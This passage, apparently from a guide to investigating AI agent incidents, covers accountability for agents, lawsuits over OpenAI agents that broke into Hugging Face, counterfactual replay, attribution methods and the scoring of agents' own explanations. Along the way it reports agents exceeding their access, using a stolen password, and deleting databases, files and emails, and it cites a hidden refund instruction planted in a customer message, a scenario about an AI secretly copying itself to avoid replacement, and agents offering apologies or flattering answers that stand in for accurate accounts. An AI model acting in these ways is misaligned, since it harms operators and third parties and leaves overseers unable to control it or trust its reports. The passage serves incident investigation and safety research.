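On the other view, a model reproduces the reason-giving but bears no consequences. A reply to the post argues that models can't make amends, pay penalties or be compelled to do anything, and that they don't persist as coherent things. The matplotlib agent published an apology and immediately went on submitting code changes elsewhere. One professor interviewed for *No One to Blame* compared AI systems to dogs, because a person bitten by a dog sues its owner.

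The post raises a related worry about researchers who write that a model "wants" or "knows" something. These words can work well for predicting the model's behaviour, but they also suggest that there is somebody who could answer for it. A reply defends the words as a useful metaphor, as long as people remember that it is one.

The second view is more convincing for current systems, for the same reason that Kun's argument about sanctions is convincing. If a model writes that it takes full responsibility, reviewers should record the statement as model output and keep looking for the person responsible.

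### The dispute over "rogue" agents

The words people use to describe an incident can also hide who made the decisions. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to using those two words for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They argue that OpenAI's decision-makers set the agents' goals and safeguards, and that calling the agents rogue shields those decisions from scrutiny. As evidence, they cite staff who did not act to shut down the agents after seeing disallowed internet access in May, let a test continue after an alert in June, and resumed testing in July after a serious internal compromise.

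Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk "building the company's defense for it". They want investigators to start with the decisions of the companies that developed and deployed the system.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, find a similar problem with the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. When a company blames an agent's "autonomous behaviour" for a deleted database, the company seems to explain the deletion but names none of the people who set the permissions, designed the training or authorised the deployment.

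The best reply is that investigators must still understand the agents' behaviour to prevent a repeat. Raftari describes incidents at Anthropic in which a third party's misconfigured test environment gave models live internet access. Some of the models compromised real systems, but an internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The network settings alone can't explain this difference. If Anthropic corrected the settings but learned nothing about the models, the next configuration error could cause the same harm.

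Evidence about behaviour can also strengthen the case against a company. To show that managers should have foreseen an attack, an investigator must find out how the models tended to behave and who knew about it. Calling an AI "rogue" doesn't always protect people from blame. A nonprofit law group that sued OpenAI in September 2026 accused it of failing to control hundreds of rogue agents that it knew were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

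Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they describe a model's outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". People make the decisions, but they often can't predict how those decisions will affect what a model does. The warning is still a good guide to writing up the findings. An agent's use of a stolen password belongs under causes and a manager's decision to resume testing under duties. Fully explaining why the agent used the password doesn't excuse the manager.

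### How the law treats the question

A court can't fine or imprison an AI system, so lawsuits over agents name companies and people. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses the idea of rogue systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state hasn't yet named.

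California's suit against OpenAI is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

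Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation. Court-ordered changes could affect how the company works whatever the penalty.

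The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has properly accounted for what happened. A company spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. According to Smalley (2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

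The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on 23 November, covers Bonta's own remarks about the suit, and there are no reports of a ruling since. The allegations mostly concern what OpenAI knew and which safeguards it left out, so the state might win without fully explaining why the agents attacked.

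In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations use the same California law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over unauthorised actions by AI agents. A Florida suit from June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users relies on a wider range of legal theories, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Negligence depends on a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability can require a company to pay even if it was careful. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

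The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. Medsker and Virmani report that a further proposal has pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act back to 2027–2028. People seeking compensation in the EU must rely largely on contracts and general liability law.

A reviewer outside a court should leave legal liability to lawyers, but can record the facts they will need. These include what each party promised, which warnings it received and when, and what it did next.

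### A table of responsibilities

The reviewer replaces each question below with a finding and a reference to the evidence for it. "None" and "not known" are acceptable findings, and several parties may share a responsibility. Blame and compensation need separate entries because a party can owe compensation without deserving blame.

| Party | Contributed to the outcome | Had a duty to prevent it | Must answer for it | Deserves blame or owes compensation |
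|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Which output or tool call led to the harm? | None; a person or organisation must hold the duty | None; file its statements as evidence | None; it can't bear a penalty or pay |
| User who gave the instruction | Which words did the agent act on? | Was checking the result part of the user's job? | To whom does the user report? | Did the user ignore a warning? |
| Operator | Which permissions and settings did it choose? | Which law, policy or authorisation record gave it the duty? | Which patients, customers or regulators can demand an explanation? | What did its managers know? What does it owe to those harmed? |
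| Supplier of the agent | Which prompt, tool or missing check played a part? | Which safeguards did the contract require? | What must it explain to the operator? | Did it knowingly omit a safeguard? Must it reimburse the operator? |
| Developer of the model | Which tendency of the model played a part, and which test shows it? | What had it promised about safety? | Which customers or regulators can question it? | Had it seen this behaviour before and failed to warn anyone? Does the law make it liable? |
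| Outside evaluator or approver | What did it approve or fail to test? | Did it have the time, information and authority to stop the action? | Who appointed it? | Did it approve without checking? Does its contract make it liable? |

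## Testing what was assumed and what could have differed

The clinic's agent acted as if Dr Lind would be away all Tuesday, and the manager acted as if the agent would ask about anything unclear. Both assumptions were wrong. The supplier can rerun the agent with the hours in the message, or with an instruction to ask, and count how often it still cancels the afternoon. It makes sense to answer "What was assumed?" and "What could have differed?" together, because the list of assumptions provides the conditions to change and the new runs show which of them mattered.

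### A wrong picture of the system

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) treats a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands based on its picture of the system's current state. Leveson calls this picture the process model. Feedback should keep the model up to date. If the feedback is missing or misleading, a controller can follow its rules perfectly and still give a harmful command.

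According to Leveson, most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements. The software does what its developers intended, but they made a wrong assumption about the system or overlooked a state it could enter. Accidents also tend to follow a change in the assumptions behind a design. For example, an agent that only drafts cancellations hardly needs a rule about half-day absences, because the person who sends them will notice the mistake. If the supplier later lets the agent send cancellations itself, the missing rule matters, even though the agent's rules are the same as before. A reviewer should therefore ask what changed in the weeks before the incident.

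CAST, Leveson's method of accident analysis, covers every person and organisation that had some control over the outcome. For each one, investigators record its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the mistaken beliefs behind those actions, and the circumstances that made the beliefs reasonable.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26, which was too short for their plane. They also believed their airport chart was accurate, although construction work had changed the route to the runway. They didn't take the missing runway lights as a warning because they thought lights were out all over the airport.

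People on the ground had mistaken beliefs too. The air traffic controller thought the plane had reached runway 22. The airline trusted a broadcast to give crews the notices about local changes, but the control tower had left some of them out. The airport authority expected the notices to explain why the chart was wrong, and it expected confused pilots to complain. Each relied on a check that somebody else wasn't making. An investigation that stopped at the crew's mistake might have led to more pilot training and left the faulty chart in use.

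### Outcomes and operations

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that AI agents create a similar gap. People ask for an outcome in ordinary language, while the system grants or refuses permission for single operations, such as running a command. Someone can approve forty-seven steps one by one without approving their combined result. At the clinic, the agent had permission to cancel an appointment and used it fourteen times, but nobody had agreed that eight patients should lose their appointments for no reason.

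Huang's examples include a coding tool at Amazon that decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Engineers had approved the tool as a coding assistant, but nobody had approved that decision. In another case, a researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

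The OpenClaw case fits the argument less well, because the researcher had stated the limit clearly and the system lost it. A reviewer should therefore check separately whether anyone wrote a condition down and whether it was still in context when the agent acted.

Huang also takes a test from work at Google DeepMind, under which an instruction defines a task only if someone can formally specify the expected outcome. Otherwise, it only grants a licence to act. Few ordinary office requests would pass, and "clear the diary" certainly wouldn't. But the test suggests a good question for the manager: could anyone have said on Monday what Tuesday's diary should look like afterwards?

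### Listing the assumptions

An investigator can find the assumptions by asking, for each action on the timeline, what had to be true for it to be the right thing to do, and writing the answer as a statement that could be false. The agent's assumptions will mostly concern its permissions, its environment and what the user wanted, while people's will mostly concern what the agent would ask about and what a safeguard would catch.

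| Assumption | Whose | Evidence | Condition to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Away on Tuesday" means the whole day | Agent | Monday's chain of thought | Write "Tuesday morning" in the message |
| The calendar's reply contains everything that matters about the absence | Agent | Inferred, because the transcript shows no other search | Add the hours of the absence to the reply |
| Permission to cancel one appointment covers a whole day's appointments | Agent | Inferred, because it didn't ask | Require approval for more than ten |
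| The agent will ask if a request is unclear | Manager | Interview | Tell the agent to ask about unclear times |
| Someone will notice a wrong cancellation before the patients hear of it | Supplier | Design notes and interview | Hold the text messages until a person has seen the list |

When a reviewer lists a statement as one of the agent's assumptions, this means only that the agent's action was right if the statement was true. So the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a language model believes anything.

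People find it hard to list what they took for granted, so the reviewer can instead ask the manager what the agent could have done on Monday that would have surprised them. If the manager answers "cancelling without asking me", they had assumed the agent would ask before cancelling, even if they never thought of it as an assumption.

### Asking the model what it would have done

The quickest way to test an assumption is to ask the model whether it would have left the afternoon alone if the message had said "Tuesday morning". The answer will probably be yes, but it is weak evidence.

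Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise assessments that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. When the answer is a prediction, it is reliable only if the model has accurate information about how it would act and reports that information faithfully.

There is little reason to count on a model to predict accurately what it would do, or to report its prediction honestly. Its original training data can't include its own behaviour, because the model didn't exist when people wrote the text. Later training seldom rewards it for making such predictions. Even a model that could predict its own behaviour might instead give the answer the questioner seems to want.

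The scenario described in a questionnaire also differs from the real situation. In one example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model reads a few sentences saying that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. A working agent would find the same news in an email, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and deployment files, and nobody would offer copying as an option. It would also have tools, memory and many steps in which to react. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests when they ran as agents.

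Critics who dispute that a model's answers about what it would do reveal a broad trait like safety call their own evidence preliminary. A reviewer also asks about only one incident and can show the model the full transcript, which removes some of the difference between the question and the situation the model acted in. But the models that Karvonen and colleagues tested had no special insight into how an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. A model's prediction is therefore a quick way to choose which conditions to test first, but it can't replace the test.

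### Running a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test puts the agent back in the situation and changes one thing. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that does this for language-model agents. For a reviewer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Restore the state just before the decision, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. Use test copies of any files and services.
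2. Run the agent several times with nothing changed, to see how often the harm occurs anyway.
3. Change one condition and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the changed version the same number of times.
5. Compare how often the harm occurred, and report how uncertain the difference is.

The changed condition can be an action, a tool's output, part of the earlier conversation or the model itself. Shah's tool can also rerun one of the model's decisions without changing anything. This helps find where a run went wrong.

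Suppose a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision before it. To find the step that mattered, the tool redraws each step in turn and checks whether the outcome changes. Redrawing a step also regenerates everything after it, so redrawing an early step may change the outcome even if that step did no harm. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still makes a detectable difference, because the refund is effectively settled after that.

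Tests have to be repeated because agents vary from run to run. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a step the full score for causing a failure if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. That works if everything after the replaced step is deterministic. But suppose an agent does harm in 40% of its unchanged runs. Even if the replacements have no effect, three new runs will include at least one harmless run about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and a reviewer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the step caused the harm.

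### What twenty runs can show

In an invented example, the supplier restores Monday's state with a test calendar and runs the agent 20 times. The agent cancels the afternoon in 8 of those runs. The supplier then adds the hours of Dr Lind's absence to the calendar's reply and runs the agent another 20 times. The agent cancels the afternoon in one of these runs.

| | Afternoon cancelled | Afternoon left alone |
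|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 8 | 12 |
| Reply with hours | 1 | 19 |

Fisher's exact test shows how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. There were 9 harmful runs among 40. If the hours made no difference, any 9 of the 40 runs were equally likely to be the harmful ones. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in the original group is

*P*(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(20, 9 − *k*) / C(40, 9)

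where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives 0.0092 for *k* = 8 and 0.0006 for *k* = 9, or 0.0098 together. The two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, which have the same probability because the groups are the same size. The total is about 0.02.

If the hours made no difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in fifty such experiments. That is decent evidence that the hours matter, but it doesn't mean there is a 2% probability that they don't.

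The size of the effect is much less certain. The rate fell from 40% to 5%, a drop of 35 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 57 points. Even if none of the changed runs had caused harm, the true rate could be as high as 14%. If the agent leaves the afternoon unchanged in 12 of the 20 identical original runs, Monday's patients were partly unlucky, and reading the transcript won't explain why Monday's run was one of the bad ones.

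Testing many assumptions makes false alarms more likely. If the supplier tests all five in the table and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 23%. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.01. The result above would not meet that threshold. The supplier should choose the conditions and the number of runs in advance, then repeat any promising result with fresh runs.

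### When either of two causes would have been enough

Changing one condition at a time can miss real causes. In a second invented case, three things are true of the clinic's system:

- A: the agent can cancel appointments without anyone's approval.
- B: an old line in the system prompt tells it to clear whole days.
- C: a note in its saved memory tells it the same thing.

The agent cancels the afternoon if A is present together with either B or C. On the day in question, all three are present.

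Under the but-for test, familiar from law, a condition is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. A is a cause by this test. B (the line in the prompt) and C (the note in the agent's memory) are not, because the agent still cancels the afternoon if only one of them is removed. But removing both would have prevented the harm. A supplier who deleted the line, saw no change and put it back would have wrongly concluded that the line was harmless.

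Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, handle this better. Imagine adding the three conditions one at a time, and note which addition first makes the harm happen. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Condition that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

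A completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C do so in one order each and get 1/6. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the probability of harm when only the conditions in the set *S* are present, the share of condition *i* among *n* conditions is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. For B, the only set that adds a nonzero term is the one containing A alone, with weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

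Blame also depends on who had which duty, so these shares don't show how to divide it. They also don't show what to repair. Requiring approval would prevent the harm, and so would removing both instructions, but removing only one would not. The findings should list both the shares and the combinations of changes that would prevent the harm.

The opposite error occurs when the harm needs two mistakes together. Correcting either one prevents the harm, so testing them one at a time makes each appear to account for all of it, and the total comes to about twice what it should be. Shah tried Shapley values on an artificial example of this kind, with a third, irrelevant step. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which added up to 0.909 against a true total of 0.91.

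Each added condition doubles the number of runs needed. Three conditions have 8 combinations, so running each one 20 times takes 160 runs. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations and would take more than 20,000 runs. Shah's tool samples some of the orders at random to keep the number manageable.

### Finding the decisive step from a log

A model that could find the decisive mistake by reading the log would save a lot of work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Who&When to test this. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

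Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and judging what a correction would have achieved. Nobody reran the systems to check these judgments, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

The researchers had GPT-4o read the same logs all at once, read them step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. It named the responsible agent correctly at most 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once, and the right step at most 14.2% of the time, when it read step by step. Random guesses would find the right step about 19% of the time in the short logs from automatically generated systems and about 4% in the longer logs from a hand-built one.

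Newer methods do better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each step properly used the information it received. Without seeing the correct answer to the task, the method identifies the right step in 54.0% of the automatically generated cases and 31.0% of the hand-built ones, and the responsible agent in 66.7% and 58.6%.

Scores on a larger successor, Who&When Pro, are higher still. *ReCast* (2026) reports that researchers created the benchmark's 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed, so the labels have a causal basis. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent cases because methods already get nearly all of them right.

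But a method can score well on such cases without doing what a reviewer needs. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple classifier that looked at each step's reasoning without comparing it to other steps. It found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs in two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one system, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the error, and models trained on that system's labels had learned to detect where the text stopped. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

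Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that an even simpler shortcut, always naming the last step, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They also replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents to look for a step that had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 cases. In most of the other cases, the agent had stopped while success was still possible.

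The question "Which step caused the failure?" may therefore have no single answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often allow several defensible answers, and that benchmarks that accept only one make models look worse than they are. A reviewer can reasonably ask a model to list three or four suspicious steps, then test each one with new runs.

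### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system of the same name that gives every party a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1, rather than naming a single culprit. The system looks for the smallest set of causes whose joint removal would have prevented the harm, sometimes while holding other conditions at their actual values. The degree is 1 divided by the total number of causes and held conditions. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the incident without it to confirm that the risk falls.

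In the clinic example with two instructions, removing A is enough, so A gets a degree of 1. B and C both have to be removed, so each gets 1/2. Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees needn't add up to 1, and here they add up to 2.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined the answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and then compared each method's verdict with the true degrees. Their measure of error adds up the differences for all parties:

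*E* = Σ | reported degree − true degree |

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, not given the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's error was less than a third of the judge's, but the comparison favours Audita because the "true" degrees come from Du and Chen's own definition of responsibility, which includes each agent's duties. Without its rules about duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time. A method that correctly calculates something else is also counted as wrong. For example, the Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would have an error of 1 when measured against the degrees of 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Even so, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita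 on the smallest model tested (0.041 against 0.111).

The experiment is more convincing as evidence that shared causes are common. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both causes, because the aggregator had a duty that would have prevented the wrong result if fulfilled. In those cases, a method that names only one cause misses the other.

Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents modelled on public accident reports. Audita made no errors on any of the five types of accident. This mostly confirms that the program computes what its designers intended, since the correct answers also come from exact reruns. The results for language models acting as judges are more useful to a reviewer. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita named nobody, but the language models named a culprit every time, although the prompt explicitly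 allowed them to answer "NONE".

On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the judge methods' range of 41.3% to 51.1%. It identified the right step in 32.1% of cases, within their range of 25.5% to 33.7%. Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun the incident.

### When the past cannot be rerun

Reviewers often can't restore the original state and have to replace live services with imitations, such as the clinic's test calendar. An imitation includes its builder's assumptions about how the real service replies. If the real calendar sometimes returned appointments in the wrong order and the builder didn't know this, the new runs would never show the problem. Comparing the imitation's replies with the real service's recorded replies will catch some of these differences.

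Even when a replay starts from the right state, a model on a company's servers may not produce exactly the same output, because the other requests the server is handling can cause small rounding differences. Shah therefore reports how often the replay reproduces the recorded actions. Du and Chen got exact repeats, but only by keeping the model's weights fixed and running one request at a time.

A retired model is a bigger problem, because a test on its successor can show whether the clinic is still at risk but not what would have prevented Monday's cancellations. The findings should name the version tested and leave the question about the old one open.

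Some influences never reach the record. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita failed to detect 0.157 of the responsibility, though it didn't assign blame wrongly as a result. Audita's computing time also doubles with each additional candidate cause, and it can handle only about eight within a second.

Hindsight affects which changes reviewers think to test. After the Comair crash, the crew obviously should have compared their compass with the runway's heading. But the airline had no procedure for this, and nobody had given the crew a reason to take extra care. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators to assume that people were doing reasonable things and to work out why their actions made sense at the time. Reviewers can apply this by testing only changes that somebody could have made with the information available before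 the incident.

The supplier should also test each change on a normal week's requests. If the agent had been required to ask before every cancellation, the eight patients would probably have kept their appointments. But a manager who gets forty such questions a day will soon approve them without reading them, so the supplier should count how many questions the agent asks during the test.

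## Judging whether the answers are adequate

The clinic's reviewer now has several answers to each question: the agent's free account, its replies to the fixed list, and letters from the manager and the supplier. Some of these will be well written but wrong, so the reviewer needs a way to score them without rewarding good writing.

### A scoring guide

The reviewer gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on five tests.

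| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address the question? | It answers another question or only apologises | It answers part of the question | It answers all of it, or says which part it can't answer |
| Is it specific? | It names no event, actor or time | It names some of them | A reader could look up every event, actor and time |
| Does the record support it? | The main claim has no support outside the answer, or conflicts with the record | The record supports the main claim but not every factual statement | Every factual statement has a pointer to a record that supports it |
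| Does it say what is unknown? | It presents guesses as facts | It admits uncertainty in general terms | It names each gap and what evidence would fill it |
| Does it hold under follow-up? | It contradicts itself or drops its main claim without new evidence | It keeps the claim but narrows it without giving a reason | It keeps the claim, or changes it because of evidence that the reviewer can check |

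A sensible rule is to accept an answer only if it scores 2 on support and at least 1 on every other test. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a false answer that is clear, detailed and firmly maintained could score 2 on three of the tests and finish with 6 out of 10. An answer that fails the rule may still be true, so it stays in the timeline as "asserted".

The agent's remark on Wednesday, that a partial cancellation might have confused people, does badly. It offers a reason, but it mentions no message or step, nothing in the transcript supports it, and it admits no uncertainty. An adequate answer from the same agent might read:

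> According to message 1, Dr Lind is away on Tuesday. In my chain of thought at 16:11, I took this to mean the whole day. The transcript contains no search for the doctor's hours. It doesn't show whether I could have searched, because nobody saved the permission settings. I can't tell whether the line in my chain of thought caused the cancellations.

This answer is duller and gives no motive, but the reviewer can check nearly all of it. Even "not known" can be an adequate answer if it comes with an explanation of where the evidence should have been and why it is missing.

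The same tests apply to answers from the people involved. If the manager writes that everyone expected the agent to ask about unclear requests, the reviewer should look for an email or a colleague to confirm it. Nobody has measured how often two reviewers would agree using this scale, so two people should score each answer separately before comparing scores. They can settle most disagreements about support by checking the record together.

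### Signs of an inadequate answer

An apology can easily take the place of an explanation. The Replit agent that erased a live database apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). A Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files also apologised (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). Another Claude agent was asked to renumber pages and deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which it blamed on "my own carelessness" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

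Carelessness is a particularly unhelpful explanation because no line in a transcript could confirm it. The professor would learn more from knowing which command the agent ran and which folder it was meant for. A quick remedy is to cross out every sentence that expresses regret and score the rest.

The passive voice can hide who acted. "Fourteen appointments were cancelled" is true whether the agent, the manager or a calendar fault cancelled them. This matters most in letters from operators and suppliers, which a lawyer may be reviewing. The reviewer can send the sentence back and ask the writer to name who or what acted.

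Hedging is harder to judge, because an honest answer often contains a "may". A hedge is useful when it gives the reviewer a next step, as in "The agent may have misread the message, and a rerun with the hours added would help to settle it". An answer like "A number of factors may have contributed" shouldn't be credited as caution, because it could never turn out to be false.

Finally, the reviewer should be suspicious of an account that has no gaps when the record does. The clinic's timeline doesn't show whether the agent could have looked up Dr Lind's hours. If the agent now says that it looked them up and found nothing, it has added something that isn't in the transcript, and the reviewer should ask for evidence of that claim first.

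### Questioning the argument itself

The follow-up test depends on good questions, and Henselmans and colleagues have a method for finding them. They developed it for moral dilemmas, where there is no agreed answer to compare the model's answer with. The method combines two ideas from philosophy. Douglas Walton and his co-authors catalogued common types of argument and listed critical questions to ask about each. According to Trudy Govier, the premises of a good argument must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

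The protocol has four steps:

1. Get a verdict. The model reads a dilemma and says in its own words what should be done. The researchers keep both the reasoning that it wrote before the verdict and the justification that it then gave to the reader. Each text goes through the remaining steps separately.
2. Identify the type of argument. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the best match from 13 types, which include arguments from consequences, from an established rule and from analogy. If none fits, it can choose from about 45 others. It then rewrites the standard questions for that type so that they mention the people and stakes in the dilemma, without adding any facts.
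3. Ask the critical questions. The model under test has to answer each one.
4. Score the defence. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, give each answer from 1 to 3 for acceptability, relevance and grounds. They also score the defence as a whole, including whether it deals fully with the questions. They note whether the model kept to its position, but this doesn't affect the quality score because changing one's mind can be reasonable.

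The remark about confusing people is an argument from consequences. Such an argument can be tested by asking how likely the consequence is, what evidence supports it, and which other consequences count against it. The agent would struggle to explain how a partial cancellation would have confused the eight afternoon patients, since they would have received no message and come in as planned. The remark therefore lacks grounds, although it sounded reasonable when the manager first read it.

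### How nine models defended themselves

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. With two judges each scoring two texts per model per dilemma, this should have produced 7,200 sets of scores. OpenAI returns GPT-5.4's reasoning only in encrypted form, which removed 400 sets, and refusals and formatting errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778.

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on at least one measure, and human reviewers settled the 352 disagreements. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who each failed a random 18.2% of the scored defences, the share that actually failed, would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed on roughly 30% of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, the two models that failed most often.

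The models generally defended themselves well, with average scores ranging from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They almost never gave irrelevant answers. When they failed, their reasons usually weren't enough to justify the conclusion. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones, but used words such as "might" and "could" about 50% more often than the other defences. Only 2.1% of the sets of scores recorded that a model had contradicted itself or abandoned its argument.

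Models defended the reasoning they had written before the verdict better than the justification they gave afterwards. This held for all eight models with readable reasoning, but the gaps were small, at 0.035 for acceptability and 0.027 for grounds on the same scale. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because models could see both the reasoning and the justification when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending that. The researchers doubt that this difference explains the whole gap, but they couldn't rule it out.

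The justification also often used a different type of argument from the reasoning, in 20.5% to 42% of the dilemmas depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. The researchers suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for a reader. Some of the changes in type may be inconsistent labelling, since one judge model did all the sorting.

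The clinic's agent shows the same pattern. Its chain of thought on Monday was about what an instruction meant, while its remark on Wednesday was about a consequence. A reviewer who sees such a change shouldn't treat the later text as a summary of the earlier one. The supplier may not be able to provide the original reasoning if the developer encrypts it.

The protocol's main weakness for an incident review is that it doesn't test whether a well-defended answer is true. This is reasonable for a dilemma, where the judges know all the facts of the case. But an agent could give cogent reasons for checking the doctor's hours when it never checked them. The reviewer should therefore check whether the answer is in the record instead of asking whether it is reasonable to believe.

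The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so no model had done anything and nobody affected by the verdict was there to object. Henselmans and colleagues note that the same models failed a separate test of whether their moral decisions stayed coherent when they acted as agents. So a model that can defend a decision may still not act consistently with it.

The protocol tends to mark a model down for qualifying its claim under questioning, and the researchers couldn't separate evasive qualifications from justified ones. This is a problem in incident reviews, where "I can't tell from the transcript" is often the best available answer. The protocol's critical questions are useful for follow-up, but reviewers shouldn't use its scores to decide which answers to accept.

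### A production database and a written confession

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day.

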